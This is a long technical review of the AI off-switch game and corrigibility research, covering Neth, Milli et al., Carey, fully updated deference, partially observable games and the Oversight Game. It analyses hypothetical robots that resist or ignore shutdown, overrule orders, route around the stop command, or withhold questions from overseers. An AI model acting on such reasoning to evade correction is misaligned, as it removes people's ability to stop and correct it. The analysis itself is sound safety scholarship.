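The two kinds of mistake have very different effects on whether a confident robot asks or simply acts. When Rob's belief runs from −10 to 90, the harm Alice prevents is 0.5·r₋ and the good she blocks is 40.5·(1 − r₊). Even if she catches every bad hotel, Rob stops asking once she wrongly refuses more than about 1.2% of the good ones. But if she never refuses a good hotel, she can approve 99% of the bad ones and Rob still has a tiny reason to ask. So an optimistic robot will keep asking a supervisor who approves nearly everything, but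 not one who refuses slightly too many good hotels. This is awkward for a safety mechanism, because the supervisor is there to catch the bad cases.

The paper presents its five numbers as sufficient for any belief and any pattern of mistakes. They are sufficient only if Alice's chance of erring on a good action doesn't depend on how good it is, and likewise for bad actions. The Alice who flips a coin when an action's value is near zero doesn't meet this condition. With her average error rates, the formulas put the value of asking at about 38.3, less than the 40 from booking, but its true value is about 40.1. Weighting each mistake by the value it loses when computing r₊ and r₋ corrects the error.

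### Listening without obeying

Deferring and acting have different results only when Alice refuses, so deferring is better exactly when the hotels she refuses are bad for her on average. Rob therefore leaves the decision to Alice only if, after hearing her "no", it would agree with her.

Suppose that she errs 2% of the time and that Rob believes the hotel's value to her is uniformly distributed between −10 and 90. If she refuses, Rob becomes about 84% sure that the hotel is bad for her. Rob still prefers to book, because a bad hotel is worth −5 to her on average and a good one is worth 45. The expected value of booking after a refusal is therefore about 2.8.

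Neth uses this case to separate deferring from learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had compared their theorem to the result that free information never makes a decision worse. But a robot that defers in the off-switch game gives up the option of overruling the human's answer. Here, deferring is worth 39.68, while listening to Alice and then deciding is worth 40, because Rob would make the booking whatever she said.

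Some misleading answers come from faulty equipment, which engineers can perhaps fix. Neth thinks others are harder to prevent, because people lie about what they want, deceive themselves, and sometimes misstate their preferences for strategic reasons. Neth doubts that designers could solve this by building a robot that gives these possibilities zero probability, because robots need an accurate picture of human psychology for many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

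### Robots that would rather not know

Neth also questions whether a robot would want the information at all. The relevant theorem, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, says that free information can't lower the expected value of a decision. It assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Agents that break these assumptions can have reason to refuse free information:

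- Some decision theories, such as the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, allow an agent to give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Evidence can point the wrong way, and an agent that gives this risk special weight may prefer to decide without the evidence.
- An agent may have imprecise beliefs, which means a range of probabilities where the usual theory has a single number. Some decision theories for such agents also tell them to avoid learning in certain cases.
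- An agent may doubt its own updating. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, and physical machines can malfunction. Neth argues that any non-zero chance of updating wrongly creates some situation in which the agent should turn free information down.

Neth argues that avoiding risk-sensitive agents, though a natural response, has a real drawback because many people are sensitive to risk and might want their machines to be too.

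This part of Neth's case weakens the original theorem less than it may seem to. If Alice never errs and her answer takes effect automatically, asking is never worse than booking or doing nothing, whatever U turns out to be. A robot doesn't need a particular attitude to risk to prefer asking, and it doesn't have to update its beliefs. Neth says in a footnote that refusing information becomes an issue when Rob hears the answer and then chooses for itself. For the game as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote it, Alice's mistaken answers are the bigger problem.

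### Whether a good prior is enough

Neth accepts that nothing has gone wrong here if Rob's prior is reasonable. Rob has good evidence that Alice will like the hotel, it knows that she sometimes misspeaks, and overruling her serves her better on average. But the off-switch game was attractive because people can't write down the right reward function, and writing down the right prior over reward functions is presumably just as hard. Rob leaves the switch alone under any prior if the human never errs, but once she errs, its behaviour depends on the prior, so the designers again have to get something right in advance.

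The reply looks weaker in a numerical example where the error rate is still 2% and Rob believes the range is −10 to 90.

- If Rob is right, booking without asking gains Alice 0.32 per hotel.
- If the true range is −40 to 60, booking without asking gives her 10, when asking would have given her 17.48. She loses 7.48 per hotel, while Rob still calculates that it is gaining her 0.32.

A designer who thought that one of these two ranges must be correct would need to be about 96% sure of the first before letting Rob skip the question. The designer could build that doubt into Rob's prior, and Rob would then make the right choice, but the designer would have to get the amount of doubt right.

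Neth also considers a milder defence, that robots would still defer in nearly all real cases. Neth replies that a single exception could have irreversible effects, as in Russell's example of a climate plan that permanently turns the sky orange. Neth also replies that nobody has given a reason to think exceptions would be rare, since people often send misleading signals. The second reply seems stronger, because the first applies to almost any safety measure that isn't guaranteed to work.

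### Options that a human can't compare

All of these examples take Rob's belief about the hotel as given. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, the robot has to learn what the human likes. The human first sends a message consisting of choices between pairs of options. In the paper's example, she compares risottos that differ only in how much butter they contain. The robot uses these comparisons to estimate a curve of how much she likes each amount, along with its uncertainty about the curve. It then has a new recipe in mind, and can impose it, keep her usual recipe, or let her decide.

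The paper reports 1,000 simulations, each with a message of 30 comparisons that included random errors, and calculates the robot's best move under four estimation methods. One method keeps only the most probable curve and discards the uncertainty, and a robot that used it never deferred. The other three keep some measure of uncertainty and led to similar decisions, although two of them rely on approximations.

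The result for the single-curve robot follows from the theorem about robots that are certain about the reward, so the simulations mostly confirm what was already clear. But they also show how a designer could produce such a robot by accident. The robot is certain only because its software stores one best guess, even though thirty noisy comparisons don't justify certainty about a person's taste in risotto.

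The paper also proves that the human does best by sending an honest message, because she and the robot have the same payoff. This partly answers Neth's worry about strategic lying. The paper makes an exception for a human who makes random errors and plays only once, and the proof doesn't cover self-deception.

Some apparent mistakes result from incomplete preferences. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider a human who judges options by more than one standard and can't always rank them. Suppose a hotel is more comfortable than Alice's usual one but further from her friends. She may have no overall preference, and if Rob insists that she choose, she may pick one hotel on Monday and the other on Tuesday. A robot that assumes she has a single utility function will treat this as random error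 and lower its estimate of her rationality, which weakens its incentive to defer to her.

Benavoli and colleagues point out that developers of language models usually collect preference data in this way, by showing people two answers and making them pick one. They propose letting people say that they can't choose, and having the robot learn several utility functions at once. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* suggests that this should make robots defer more often, since several functions are harder to estimate than one. But a stop button has no setting for "I can't choose", so the proposal requires giving people more ways to answer than the off-switch game does.

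### A robot that may refuse orders

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that learns from a human's orders but keeps the option to overrule them, which a deferring robot gives up. The human and the robot face a long series of separate decisions. Each time, the human orders an action, and the robot then does whatever it judges best. The reward is a weighted sum of the action's features, which for a hotel might be price and distance from the station. The human knows the weights, and the robot has to infer them from her orders.

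The paper defines the robot's autonomy advantage as the extra reward it expects compared with following every order. The paper writes this as Δ, but it is a different quantity from the incentive to defer. If the robot's model is correct, the advantage of the best policy is never negative, because the robot can always follow the order.

The paper then proves that the best robot obeys blindly if and only if the human is rational. If she never errs, each order rules out all the weights that would have made another action better. Her latest order is then the best action under every remaining set of weights, so the robot gains nothing by refusing. If she does err, the robot gradually learns the true weights, provided that its prior doesn't exclude them. In the long run, it follows her orders only when they are the best available and chooses the better action when she errs.

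Milli and colleagues simulated this with 10 actions and 10 features, random weights and feature values, and a fairly noisy human (β = 0.5 in the convention used here). The robot soon did better than one that always obeyed, and it obeyed less as it learned. When the human made more errors, the robot's eventual advantage was larger but took longer to appear, because her orders were also worse evidence about the weights.

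The simulated robot used maximum likelihood, which means that it picked the weights that made her past orders most probable and ignored any prior. The fully Bayesian robot is optimal if its model is correct, but maximum likelihood has two advantages over it:

- It follows her first order whenever some set of weights could make that order best, so it starts out by giving her the benefit of the doubt. (The weights need an upper limit for this to work.) A Bayesian robot may refuse even the first order if its prior points strongly the other way.
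- It makes the same choices even if it has the wrong β. Her orders depend only on β multiplied by the weights, so a wrong β makes all the estimated weights too large or too small by the same factor. The ranking of actions doesn't change. A Bayesian robot has to balance her orders against its prior, and β determines how much her orders count.

The second result is reassuring about one kind of misspecification, but it applies only if the human is noisily rational, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that humans aren't.

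### Missing features

A robot that has the wrong list of features has a more serious problem. Suppose a coffee robot can add no sugar, one spoonful or two, and believes that each spoonful is worth the same number of points to the human, either positive or negative. If the number is positive, two spoonfuls are best, and if it is negative, none is best. If the human orders one spoonful, neither case makes that the best choice, so the robot treats the order as a mistake and brings her something else. Milli and colleagues prove more generally that a robot acting on its estimate of the weights will never carry out an order that no possible weights could make best.

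In the paper's simulations, a robot whose model of the reward was missing features obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that followed every order. A robot whose model included extra features that did not affect the reward obeyed more than it would have with the correct features. It still did better than a robot that followed every order, and its advantage eventually reached the maximum. This makes sense, because a robot with more features has more ways to explain an order. The paper advises designers to err on the side of a more complex model.

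Milli and colleagues also propose a check for missing features. The robot starts with a trial period in which it obeys every order. For each order, it fits the weights to that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the ordered action. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features should nearly always agree with the order. If the agreement rate is too low, the robot concludes that its model is wrong and obeys from then on. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than the unchecked one when features were missing, and just as well when no features were missing.

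The paper concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, also want machines that can refuse orders, but would require them to give reasons and let people override some refusals.

### An error in the reward model

The check works only if the rest of the robot's model is sound. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs games in which it isn't. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework to which the off-switch game belongs. In it, a robot shares a human's reward function but has to learn what it is. Researchers now often call these models assistance games.)

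In Carey's basic game, the robot can take a safe action worth 1 or start a risky plan. The plan is worth 2 to half of all humans and −50 to the other half, so the robot needs to find out which kind of human it has. But one robot in ten has a sign error in its code, so that it adds 52 points where it should subtract them. The faulty robot values the plan at 2 for the first kind of human and 54 for the second. It prefers the plan to the safe action in both cases, so learning which kind of human it has doesn't change its choice. In 5% of games, a faulty robot meets a human who hates the plan, and she gets −50. These games lower the average result by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever orders the humans give.

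Adding a shutdown command partway through the plan doesn't help. Shutting down is worth 0, and the faulty robot believes that carrying on is worth at least 2 to any human. Like the order for one spoonful of sugar, the shutdown command makes no sense under any preference that the robot considers possible. Carey's robot assumes that humans choose at random less than 1% of the time, but it has ruled out every other explanation, so it concludes that the command was a random choice.

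Carey then tries several repairs:

- Hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown command. The human can now order the safe action first and shutdown second. A sound robot takes the safe action for 1, a faulty one starts the plan and then halts for 0, and the average is 0.9.
- This fails if the robot can reach its goal by a route on which nobody can give the command. The faulty robot knows about the hard-coding, so it takes that route.
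- Paying the robot a large reward for shutting down makes the faulty robot shut down, but the sound one does the same and never does anything useful.
- Compensating the robot for what it loses by shutting down, as in utility indifference, works if the detour costs it a little. It fails if the detour brings a small gain, for instance because the robot can use the button's parts for something else.

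Carey also describes a fault that the check by Milli and colleagues would miss. Suppose the robot's software treats two different actions, one good and one bad, as the same action, and always performs the bad one. During the trial period, the human keeps ordering the good action. The robot predicts her orders perfectly, passes the check, and then does the bad action forever. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will never obey a shutdown command again, even though it passed a test of obedience.

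These cases are constructed and the one-in-ten fault rate is assumed, so they can't be used to estimate how often real systems would fail in this way. They show that the theorems don't protect against a robot that is wrong about what the human could possibly want. People press an emergency stop largely because they suspect that something like this has happened. Carey would therefore make shutdown depend on a small, separate module that engineers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. The robot would also need a slight incentive to keep the module. Carey thought such a design feasible but left it to later work.

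### When the robot has nothing left to learn

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2015 corrigibility paper, has raised a more general objection, usually called the problem of fully updated deference. In the off-switch game, the robot has a reason to accept shutdown because the human knows something that it doesn't. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that such a robot can usually do better by observing people to learn what it needs, after which it has no further reason to defer.

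The essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains this with a robot that has three equally likely theories about what humans want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch, which makes the blue theory very unlikely. If the robot now guesses between the other two, it has a 50% chance of being right. If it lets itself be switched off, people will pursue what they really want, which might satisfy the correct theory to, say, 60%, so shutdown is better than guessing. But the robot could do better than either by refusing to shut down, finding out which theory is correct, and satisfying it almost completely.

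The robot can foresee all this, so it has a reason to resist shutdown now in order to learn later. If none of its three theories is right, it will act on a wrong one with great confidence, because no amount of observation can lead it to a theory it never considered.

One of Russell's replies was that the robot's plan to stay on and keep observing is itself an action, so the off-switch theorem applies to it. Unless the robot is certain what the human will say, it should propose the plan and let her stop it. If observing is guaranteed to be harmless, there is no problem. This reply is correct under the theorem's assumptions, but it requires the robot to take her "no" as evidence that observing is bad for her, and Carey's faulty robot would treat that "no" as a mistake.

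Russell also objected that the paperclip example gives the robot an absurd prior, which puts zero probability on everything except three kinds of office supplies. He argued that a robot with a broad prior should never become completely certain of something false. Yudkowsky answered that the robot will stop asking and start acting even without certainty, once it no longer expects to find evidence that would settle its remaining doubts. From then on it can act on the average of the reward functions it still considers possible, exactly as if it had a fixed objective.

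They disagreed most clearly about how wrong that average would be. Russell suggested that if the prior excludes the true utility function but includes one that is 0.1% different, humans would still get at least 99.9% of the possible value, probably far more than they could achieve alone. Yudkowsky expects the average to end up far from human values under any learning rule anyone can currently state. Neither offered a way to measure the error. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* concludes that the dispute depends on whether the robot could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

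Human error seems to be only part of the problem. A comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a post about the assumptions of the off-switch game, also argues that an irrational human does little damage if the robot knows exactly how she is irrational, and that problems arise when the robot's model of her, or its prior over her values, is wrong. In the missing-feature simulations, a mild example of this, the robots kept learning from a human's orders but could still do worse than if they had simply obeyed her.

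Another possible reply is to accept Yudkowsky's conclusion but deny that it is bad. A robot that has learned everything about what people want should act on it, just as a good parent doesn't obey every order from an angry toddler. A patient robot would also spend a very long time learning before doing anything irreversible. But this reply assumes that the robot is learning from a correct model, which is the point in dispute.

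Other researchers have stopped relying on the robot's uncertainty to make it accept shutdown. Benavoli and colleagues give the shutdown instruction absolute priority over the robot's task, so no gain on the task can justify evading it. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* splits the robot's utility into five parts ranked in strict order. Deference, keeping the switch accessible and the task are separate parts, and the paper proves that such a robot stays correctable in a version of the off-switch game. A robot that puts shutdown first would stop for Alice even if it were sure she was wrong, and it would also stop for the toddler in the self-driving car.

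## Theory: private information, repeated rounds and the cost of asking

Alice could judge hotels perfectly and still give Rob bad answers if Rob has seen something about the hotel that she hasn't. The original theorem assumes the human knows what the action is worth to her, but that often depends on facts only the machine has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and lets the human and the machine each see part of the situation. The two still share one payoff, asking doesn't reduce it, the human is rational, and there is only one round. Any failure to defer must therefore come from the difference in what they see.

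### Deleting files

In the main example, a woman wants a machine to help her delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. Another program writes the deletion code, which is equally likely to be legacy code that works only on 1.0 or modern code that works only on 2.0. Only the machine has inspected the code. The machine can run it at once, ask her, or abandon the deletion, which is worth 0. The table shows what running the code is worth to both of them.

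| Her computer | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code fails harmlessly on the newer one.

Suppose the machine always asks. If she has version 1.0, running unknown code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. If she has version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she agrees. The code runs only on version 2.0, so the average payoff over the four equally likely cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

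Now suppose the machine runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She gives the same answers as before, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. No other joint plan does as well. (If both of them knew everything, they could reach 2.)

Always asking does worse because she refuses legacy code on version 1.0, where it would work, and allows it on version 2.0, where it fails. These are the best answers she can give with what she knows, so they aren't errors. But when the machine holds legacy code, asking is worth −1/2 and running the code is worth 1, so its incentive to defer is −3/2.

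The machine can solve this problem by telling her which code it has. Garber and colleagues prove that if the machine can report everything it has observed, there is an optimal plan in which it always defers.

### When one side knows everything the other knows

The same reasoning gives a more general result, which holds even if neither the human nor the machine knows the whole situation. There is an optimal plan in which the machine always defers if its observations add nothing to the human's, and one in which it never defers if the human's observations add nothing to its own. In either case, the better-informed player can work out what any joint plan would have done and do it, so the other player's involvement can't improve the result.

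The 2017 game belongs to the first case, because the robot has no private information and the human knows U. An assistant that has read every file on the human's computer is closer to the second case, though she may still have information about her own preferences that the assistant lacks.

Garber and colleagues use small examples to show that, between these two cases, a machine does not necessarily defer more when the human knows more or when the machine knows less.

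### Informing the human better

A variant of the file example has three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code, A and B.

| Her computer | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first she can see only the first digit of the version number. She refuses if it is 1, because running the code is then worth −3/4 on average, and agrees if it is 2. The best plan is for the machine to ask about both types of code, for an average payoff of 1. (The paper's appendix prints 2/3 here, but the main text is right.)

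Then she learns the full version number. The best plan is now for the machine to run code A without asking and to ask only about code B, and the payoff rises to 4/3. Always asking would give 7/6.

When she saw only the first digit, she blocked code A on both older versions, giving up a gain of 1 on version 1.0 and avoiding a loss of 2 on version 1.1. Once she can recognise version 1.1, she allows code there because code B works well on it. If the machine asked about code A, she would allow it on version 1.1, the only version where it does harm, and block it on version 1.0, where it is useful, so the machine stops asking.

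### Informing the machine less

The next example has a bug-fixing assistant and a programmer who is equally likely to be a novice or an expert. The programmer knows which she is, and the assistant sees how many bugs there are. Trying to fix them can introduce new ones.

| Programmer | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

If the assistant can tell all three levels apart, it asks when there are few or some bugs and goes ahead when there are many. When asked, the novice says yes and the expert says no, so the outcome is always right and the average payoff is 11/6.

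Now suppose the assistant can't distinguish "some" bugs from "many". When the level could be either, an attempted fix is worth (−1 + 2)/2 = 1/2 to an expert and more to a novice, so the assistant goes ahead at either level and asks only when there are few bugs. Because it can no longer pick out the cases in which the expert's refusal would have been useful, it asks a third of the time instead of two thirds, and the average falls to 5/3.

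### Adding a limited message

Letting a machine report everything restores full deference, but letting it report a little can reduce it. Garber and colleagues' example is abstract, but we can read it as three types of code and four computers. The machine sees the code and the human sees the computer. (The payoffs printed in the paper produce a tie between two plans. The table raises one entry, code 3 on computer 3, from 2 to 3 to break it.)

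| Her computer | Code 1 (25%) | Code 2 (25%) | Code 3 (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +20 | −40 | −2 |
| 2 | −40 | +20 | −2 |
| 3 | −40 | −40 | +3 |
| 4 | +40 | +40 | +20 |

Without messages, the machine's best policy is always to ask. She agrees only on computer 4, where everything works, and the average is 7.5.

Suppose the machine can now attach one of two labels to its question. The labels are most useful for separating code 1 from code 2, since confusing them lowers the payoff by 40. If the machine also asked about code 3, it would have to reuse one of the labels, making that label less informative. Code 3 is worth running on average, so the machine runs it without asking. The payoff rises to about 9.9, and the machine now asks only half the time. By making code 3 more common, Garber and colleagues can push the share of cases in which the machine asks as close to zero as they like. With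 a third label, the machine could again ask every time.

### How much these examples prove

Garber and colleagues also prove that giving either player more information, or more messages, never lowers the best payoff the two can reach together. A designer who tracked only payoffs would therefore see the better-informed human and the labelled questions as improvements, although the human now decides less often.

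Avoiding shutdown isn't obviously bad here, since the plans maximise the human's own payoff. Garber and colleagues answer that the payoff in the model may only approximate what she wants, so avoiding shutdown to maximise it could be a problem. That seems right, but the model itself doesn't include this mismatch, so within it the machine that runs legacy code without asking is serving her well.

The plans also require a lot of coordination. Finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large game, and the human may not reason about why the machine is asking. Garber and colleagues therefore consider a human who answers from her own observations alone. The first two effects remain, and giving her more information can now also lower the payoff. Suppose the action is worth +1 on the first of three computers, −4 on the third, and either +2 or −3 on the second,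 depending on the code.

- If she knows exactly which computer she has, she allows the action only on the first, and the average is 1/3.
- If she knows only whether it is the third, she allows it on the other two. The machine can then ask when it has the good code and drop the bad code, and the average is 1/2.

A machine that maximised their shared payoff would prefer to keep her uninformed. Garber and colleagues leave open whether examples like these are common outside the paper, but the examples show that better information or more communication does not always make a machine easier to stop.

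### Another source of information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had warned that a robot able to learn about U from another source might bypass the human. Using another source can be better than asking her only if her answers are sometimes wrong.

Suppose Rob has his original belief that a hotel is worth between −40 and 60 to Alice, and she gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whatever the stakes. Asking her is worth 18 − 0.1 × 26 = 15.4, well above the 10 from booking at once. But Rob can also read her old travel reviews, which reveal only whether the hotel's value to her is above or below 10.

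- If the value is above 10, Rob is sure the hotel is good for her and books it, for an average of 35. Asking would only add the risk of a wrong refusal.
- If the value is below 10, the hotel is probably bad. Asking is worth 1 − 0.1 × 17 = −0.7, so Rob does better by giving up on it.

Reading the reviews is worth 17.5 on average, and Rob never asks Alice. The reviews are a fairly crude source, but they remove most of the uncertainty that gave Rob a reason to ask her. If a source revealed everything Alice knows, Rob would never need to defer to her.

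More information made the bug-fixing assistant ask more often, because learning about the code helped it see when the programmer's knowledge of her own skill mattered. More information makes Rob ask less often, because it learns about Alice's tastes, which she could have told it. The effect on asking therefore depends on whether the new information adds to what the human knows or replaces it.

Rob's use of the reviews is a small example of fully updated deference. This makes it harder to rely on the off-switch result for present-day systems, because they can learn about people from much more than their stop commands.

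### A hundred rounds

Garber and colleagues keep the game to one round with no penalty for asking, but they credit earlier follow-up work with relaxing both assumptions. To see the effect of extra rounds, suppose Rob books a room for Alice on each of 100 nights, choosing between two hotels. Each hotel has a fixed value per night, which Rob believes lies between −40 and 60. In this version Alice can't cut the power herself, but she can tell Rob to shut down, and Rob then decides whether to comply. Shutting down ends the game.

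On the first night, Rob proposes one hotel and Alice tells it to shut down. In a one-round game Rob would comply, because it has learned that the hotel is bad for her and being off is worth 0. But 99 nights remain, and Rob hasn't asked about the second hotel. Alice has a 60% chance of approving it, and it would then be worth 30 a night on average, so staying on is worth about 0.6 × 30 × 99 = 1,782. Rob books nothing that night, stays on, and proposes the second hotel the next day.

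Rob has understood her refusal correctly and still disobeys the order. This happens partly because Alice has only two replies, so "shut down" has to mean both "not this hotel" and "stop altogether". Adding a third reply, "wait", fixes this under the original assumptions. If the second hotel is good for her, she says "wait", and Rob stays on and proposes it. If she says "shut down", Rob can infer that neither hotel is good for her, so it loses nothing by complying.

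For the repair to work, she has to know the value of options that Rob hasn't proposed yet and pick the right reply. Even then, Rob only breaks even by shutting down, so a small doubt about her reply can keep Rob on. Suppose she confuses "wait" and "shut down" 1% of the time and makes no other mistakes. After hearing "shut down", Rob still gives the second hotel a 1.5% chance of being good. With 99 nights left, asking about it is worth about 44, so Rob stays on. A longer job makes the problem worse, because the same doubt applies to more nights. It is also hard for a person to know the value of every option in advance. The woman who hits the button to save her wine glass, for example, certainly hasn't considered everything else the robot arm could do that evening.

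Mistakes also become more likely when a machine proposes a long plan with many branches, because people find it hard to work out what the whole plan is worth. Proposing one small step at a time doesn't always help, since a small step can also be hard to judge. For example, few people could say whether sending one particular bit over a network is harmful.

Rob disobeys only mildly when it stays on against orders. It does nothing for a night and then asks about something else, which is much less dangerous than booking the hotel Alice refused. This restraint depends on Rob reading the refusal correctly, so it doesn't protect against a robot like Carey's, which dismisses the refusal as a random choice.

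### Paying for each question

Asking about one step at a time also means asking often, and each question takes someone's time. If a question costs c, Rob should ask only when its incentive to defer exceeds c. For a uniform belief from −a to 100 − a, with a at most 50, that incentive is a²/200, so Rob should ask only when a is above √(200c).

With c = 1, Rob asks about a hotel only if it sees more than about a 14% chance that the hotel is bad for Alice. If Rob is 90% sure that each of 100 different hotels is good for her, asking about all of them would prevent a loss of 50 from bad bookings but add a loss of 100 from interruptions. A rational Rob therefore books all 100 without asking, and about ten of them are bad for her.

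In the one-round game, acting without asking is the same as bypassing the switch. Over many rounds, a robot can do the first without the second. A robot arm could clear the plates without asking about each one and still halt whenever someone pressed the button. Most people would probably want an arm like that. But calculating the expected utility of asking doesn't guarantee that the arm will halt, and if an action takes effect instantly, nobody has time to press the button.

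### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) builds the cost of asking into a game with many steps. It starts with a trained agent whose policy is fixed and adds a choice on top of that policy. At each step, the agent can "play", which means carrying out the action its policy recommends, or "ask". At the same time, the human chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee", since she can't watch everything.

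| Agent's move | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Play | The agent's action goes ahead | The agent's action goes ahead |
| Ask | The agent's action goes ahead | She can allow it, replace it or shut the agent down |

Her oversight has an effect only if the agent asks. As in the off-switch game, the agent can cut her out.

The main guarantee concerns an agent that becomes more independent. It needs two conditions. The first is that the interaction is a Markov potential game. In such a game, there is a single shared quantity Φ, and whenever one player changes its policy while the other's stays fixed, the change in that player's value equals the change in Φ. Each player's value is then Φ plus a remainder that the player's own policy can't affect:

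- agent's value = Φ + a remainder that depends only on the human's policy
- human's value = Φ + a remainder that depends only on the agent's policy

The second condition, which Overman and Bayati call the ask-burden assumption, is that the human's remainder doesn't fall when the agent switches from asking to playing in some situation. Roughly, being asked doesn't benefit her except through its effect on what happens.

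By the theorem, if the agent does at least as well by switching from asking to playing in some situation, the switch can't make the human worse off. This is because the agent's remainder doesn't change, so if its value hasn't fallen, Φ hasn't fallen either. The human's value changes by the change in Φ plus the change in her remainder, and neither change is negative.

The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the human identical rewards, as Overman and Bayati do in their main experiment. The theorem is then nearly trivial, because anything that benefits one player benefits the other by the same amount. It is informative only when their rewards differ, and its protection can then be weak. If each player's reward departs from a shared reward by at most κ per step, the human can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ) from such a switch, where γ is the discount factor, the weight on each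 step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.99 this is 400κ, so a private penalty of 0.5 per step would permit a loss of 200, compared with the penalty of 50 for a safety violation in the experiments. The bound may be very loose, since a test in which the players had separate penalties of up to 0.5 ended with no violations.

The main experiment uses a 15-by-15 grid divided into four rooms. Overman and Bayati first trained an agent to walk from one corner to the opposite one and froze its policy. They then declared a random quarter of the open squares forbidden, while leaving a safe route. Under the old policy, the agent walked straight through forbidden squares. In the added layer, the agent and the human shared a reward of −50 for each violation, −0.1 for asking and −0.05 for overseeing, plus a small penalty per step. When the agent asked and the human oversaw, the program replaced the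 agent's move with a random safe one, to represent a person who can recognise danger but doesn't know the way.

Both players learned by trial and error over 10,000 training rounds. At first they asked and oversaw almost everywhere, more than was needed. After about 3,500 rounds they began to rely on the old policy in safe areas and to ask and oversee near forbidden squares. Violations fell to zero. The agent still reached the far corner, but by a less efficient route, because the safe moves were random and did not reliably take it closer.

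The "human" in this experiment was also a learning program with the same reward as the agent, so the result shows that two cooperative learners can find a sensible division of labour, not that a person would oversee at the right moments. A revised version of the paper adds a test with language models in both roles, on tasks such as giving party guests access to a smart lock when the host hasn't said when the access should end. Across ten training runs, the model playing the agent asked at 99.2% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones.

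Overman and Bayati recover the off-switch game by restricting theirs. There is only one decision, the human always oversees, and she can only allow the proposed action or shut the agent down. Playing then corresponds to acting at once, and asking to deferring. (The agent has no move for switching itself off, so one of the original three options is missing.)

The incentive to defer has a different source, though. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot asks because it is uncertain about what the human wants and expects her answer to reflect it. The agent on the grid asks because, during training, playing near forbidden squares led to penalties and asking reduced their number. It needs no prior over her preferences, so its designers don't have to choose a good one. But it also has no reason to ask about a danger unlike anything in its training, and it has no model of what she wants that her interventions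 could update.

Someone also has to specify the violations. Overman and Bayati assume that the human can identify unsafe actions even if she can't say what a good one would be, as when an amateur programmer knows that a coding assistant mustn't delete important files. This requires less than writing down her whole utility function, but the agent isn't penalized for a danger missing from the list. They acknowledge that the layer must be enforceable on an agent that may be very capable, and that the two players need a safe place to learn, since the agent on the grid found out about forbidden squares by entering them. They also point out that a person who understands the task poorly may be able to answer a question only by halting the work, and that an agent that learns from the results may then learn to stop asking.

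## Theory: turning a stop into an estimate of reward

The agent on Overman and Bayati's grid learns when to ask, but it doesn't learn what the human wants from the answers. To learn that from a stop, a robot needs the probability that the human would press the button under each reward function she might have. The off-switch game gives this probability for a single proposed action. A robot arm halfway through clearing a table is a harder case, because it has already done some things, was about to do others, and will freeze in some position when she presses the button.

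Jeon and colleagues noticed that earlier work hadn't spelled out how to learn a reward from being switched off. Their general method, reward-rational choice, treats whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options, called the choice set. A grounding function maps each option to a robot trajectory, because a reward function can score trajectories but not button presses.

For off feedback, the choice set has two members, pressing and doing nothing. Doing nothing stands for ξ, the trajectory that the robot would have completed. Pressing stands for ξ_stop, which follows the same path up to the press and then stands still for the rest of the time. If she is noisily rational,

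P(stop | r) = e^(β·r(ξ_stop)) / (e^(β·r(ξ_stop)) + e^(β·r(ξ)))

and the robot updates its belief about her reward function r by Bayes' rule:

P(r | stop) ∝ P(stop | r) × P(r)

If she doesn't press, the robot uses 1 − P(stop | r) instead.

This is the formula from the one-shot game with U replaced by r(ξ) − r(ξ_stop), the difference in reward between carrying on and freezing. If rewards add up over time, those from before the press cancel out, so the two plates the arm has already cleared don't affect the calculation.

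In the one-shot game, being off is worth 0 by definition. Here the frozen position has its own reward, which can be bad. An arm that freezes while tilting a full glass over the carpet may do more damage than one that finishes the movement. If she lets that arm continue, she shows only that she prefers the rest of the movement to the freeze.

### A worked example

Suppose the arm is closing on the wine glass and considers two hypotheses. Under A, she wants the glass left alone, and carrying on is worth −4. Under B, she wants it cleared, and carrying on is worth +2. Stopping is worth 0 under both, β is 1, and the robot starts with a 20% probability that A is true.

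| What she does | Probability under A | Probability under B | Belief in A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses the button | 98.2% | 11.9% | 67% |
| Does nothing | 1.8% | 88.1% | 0.5% |

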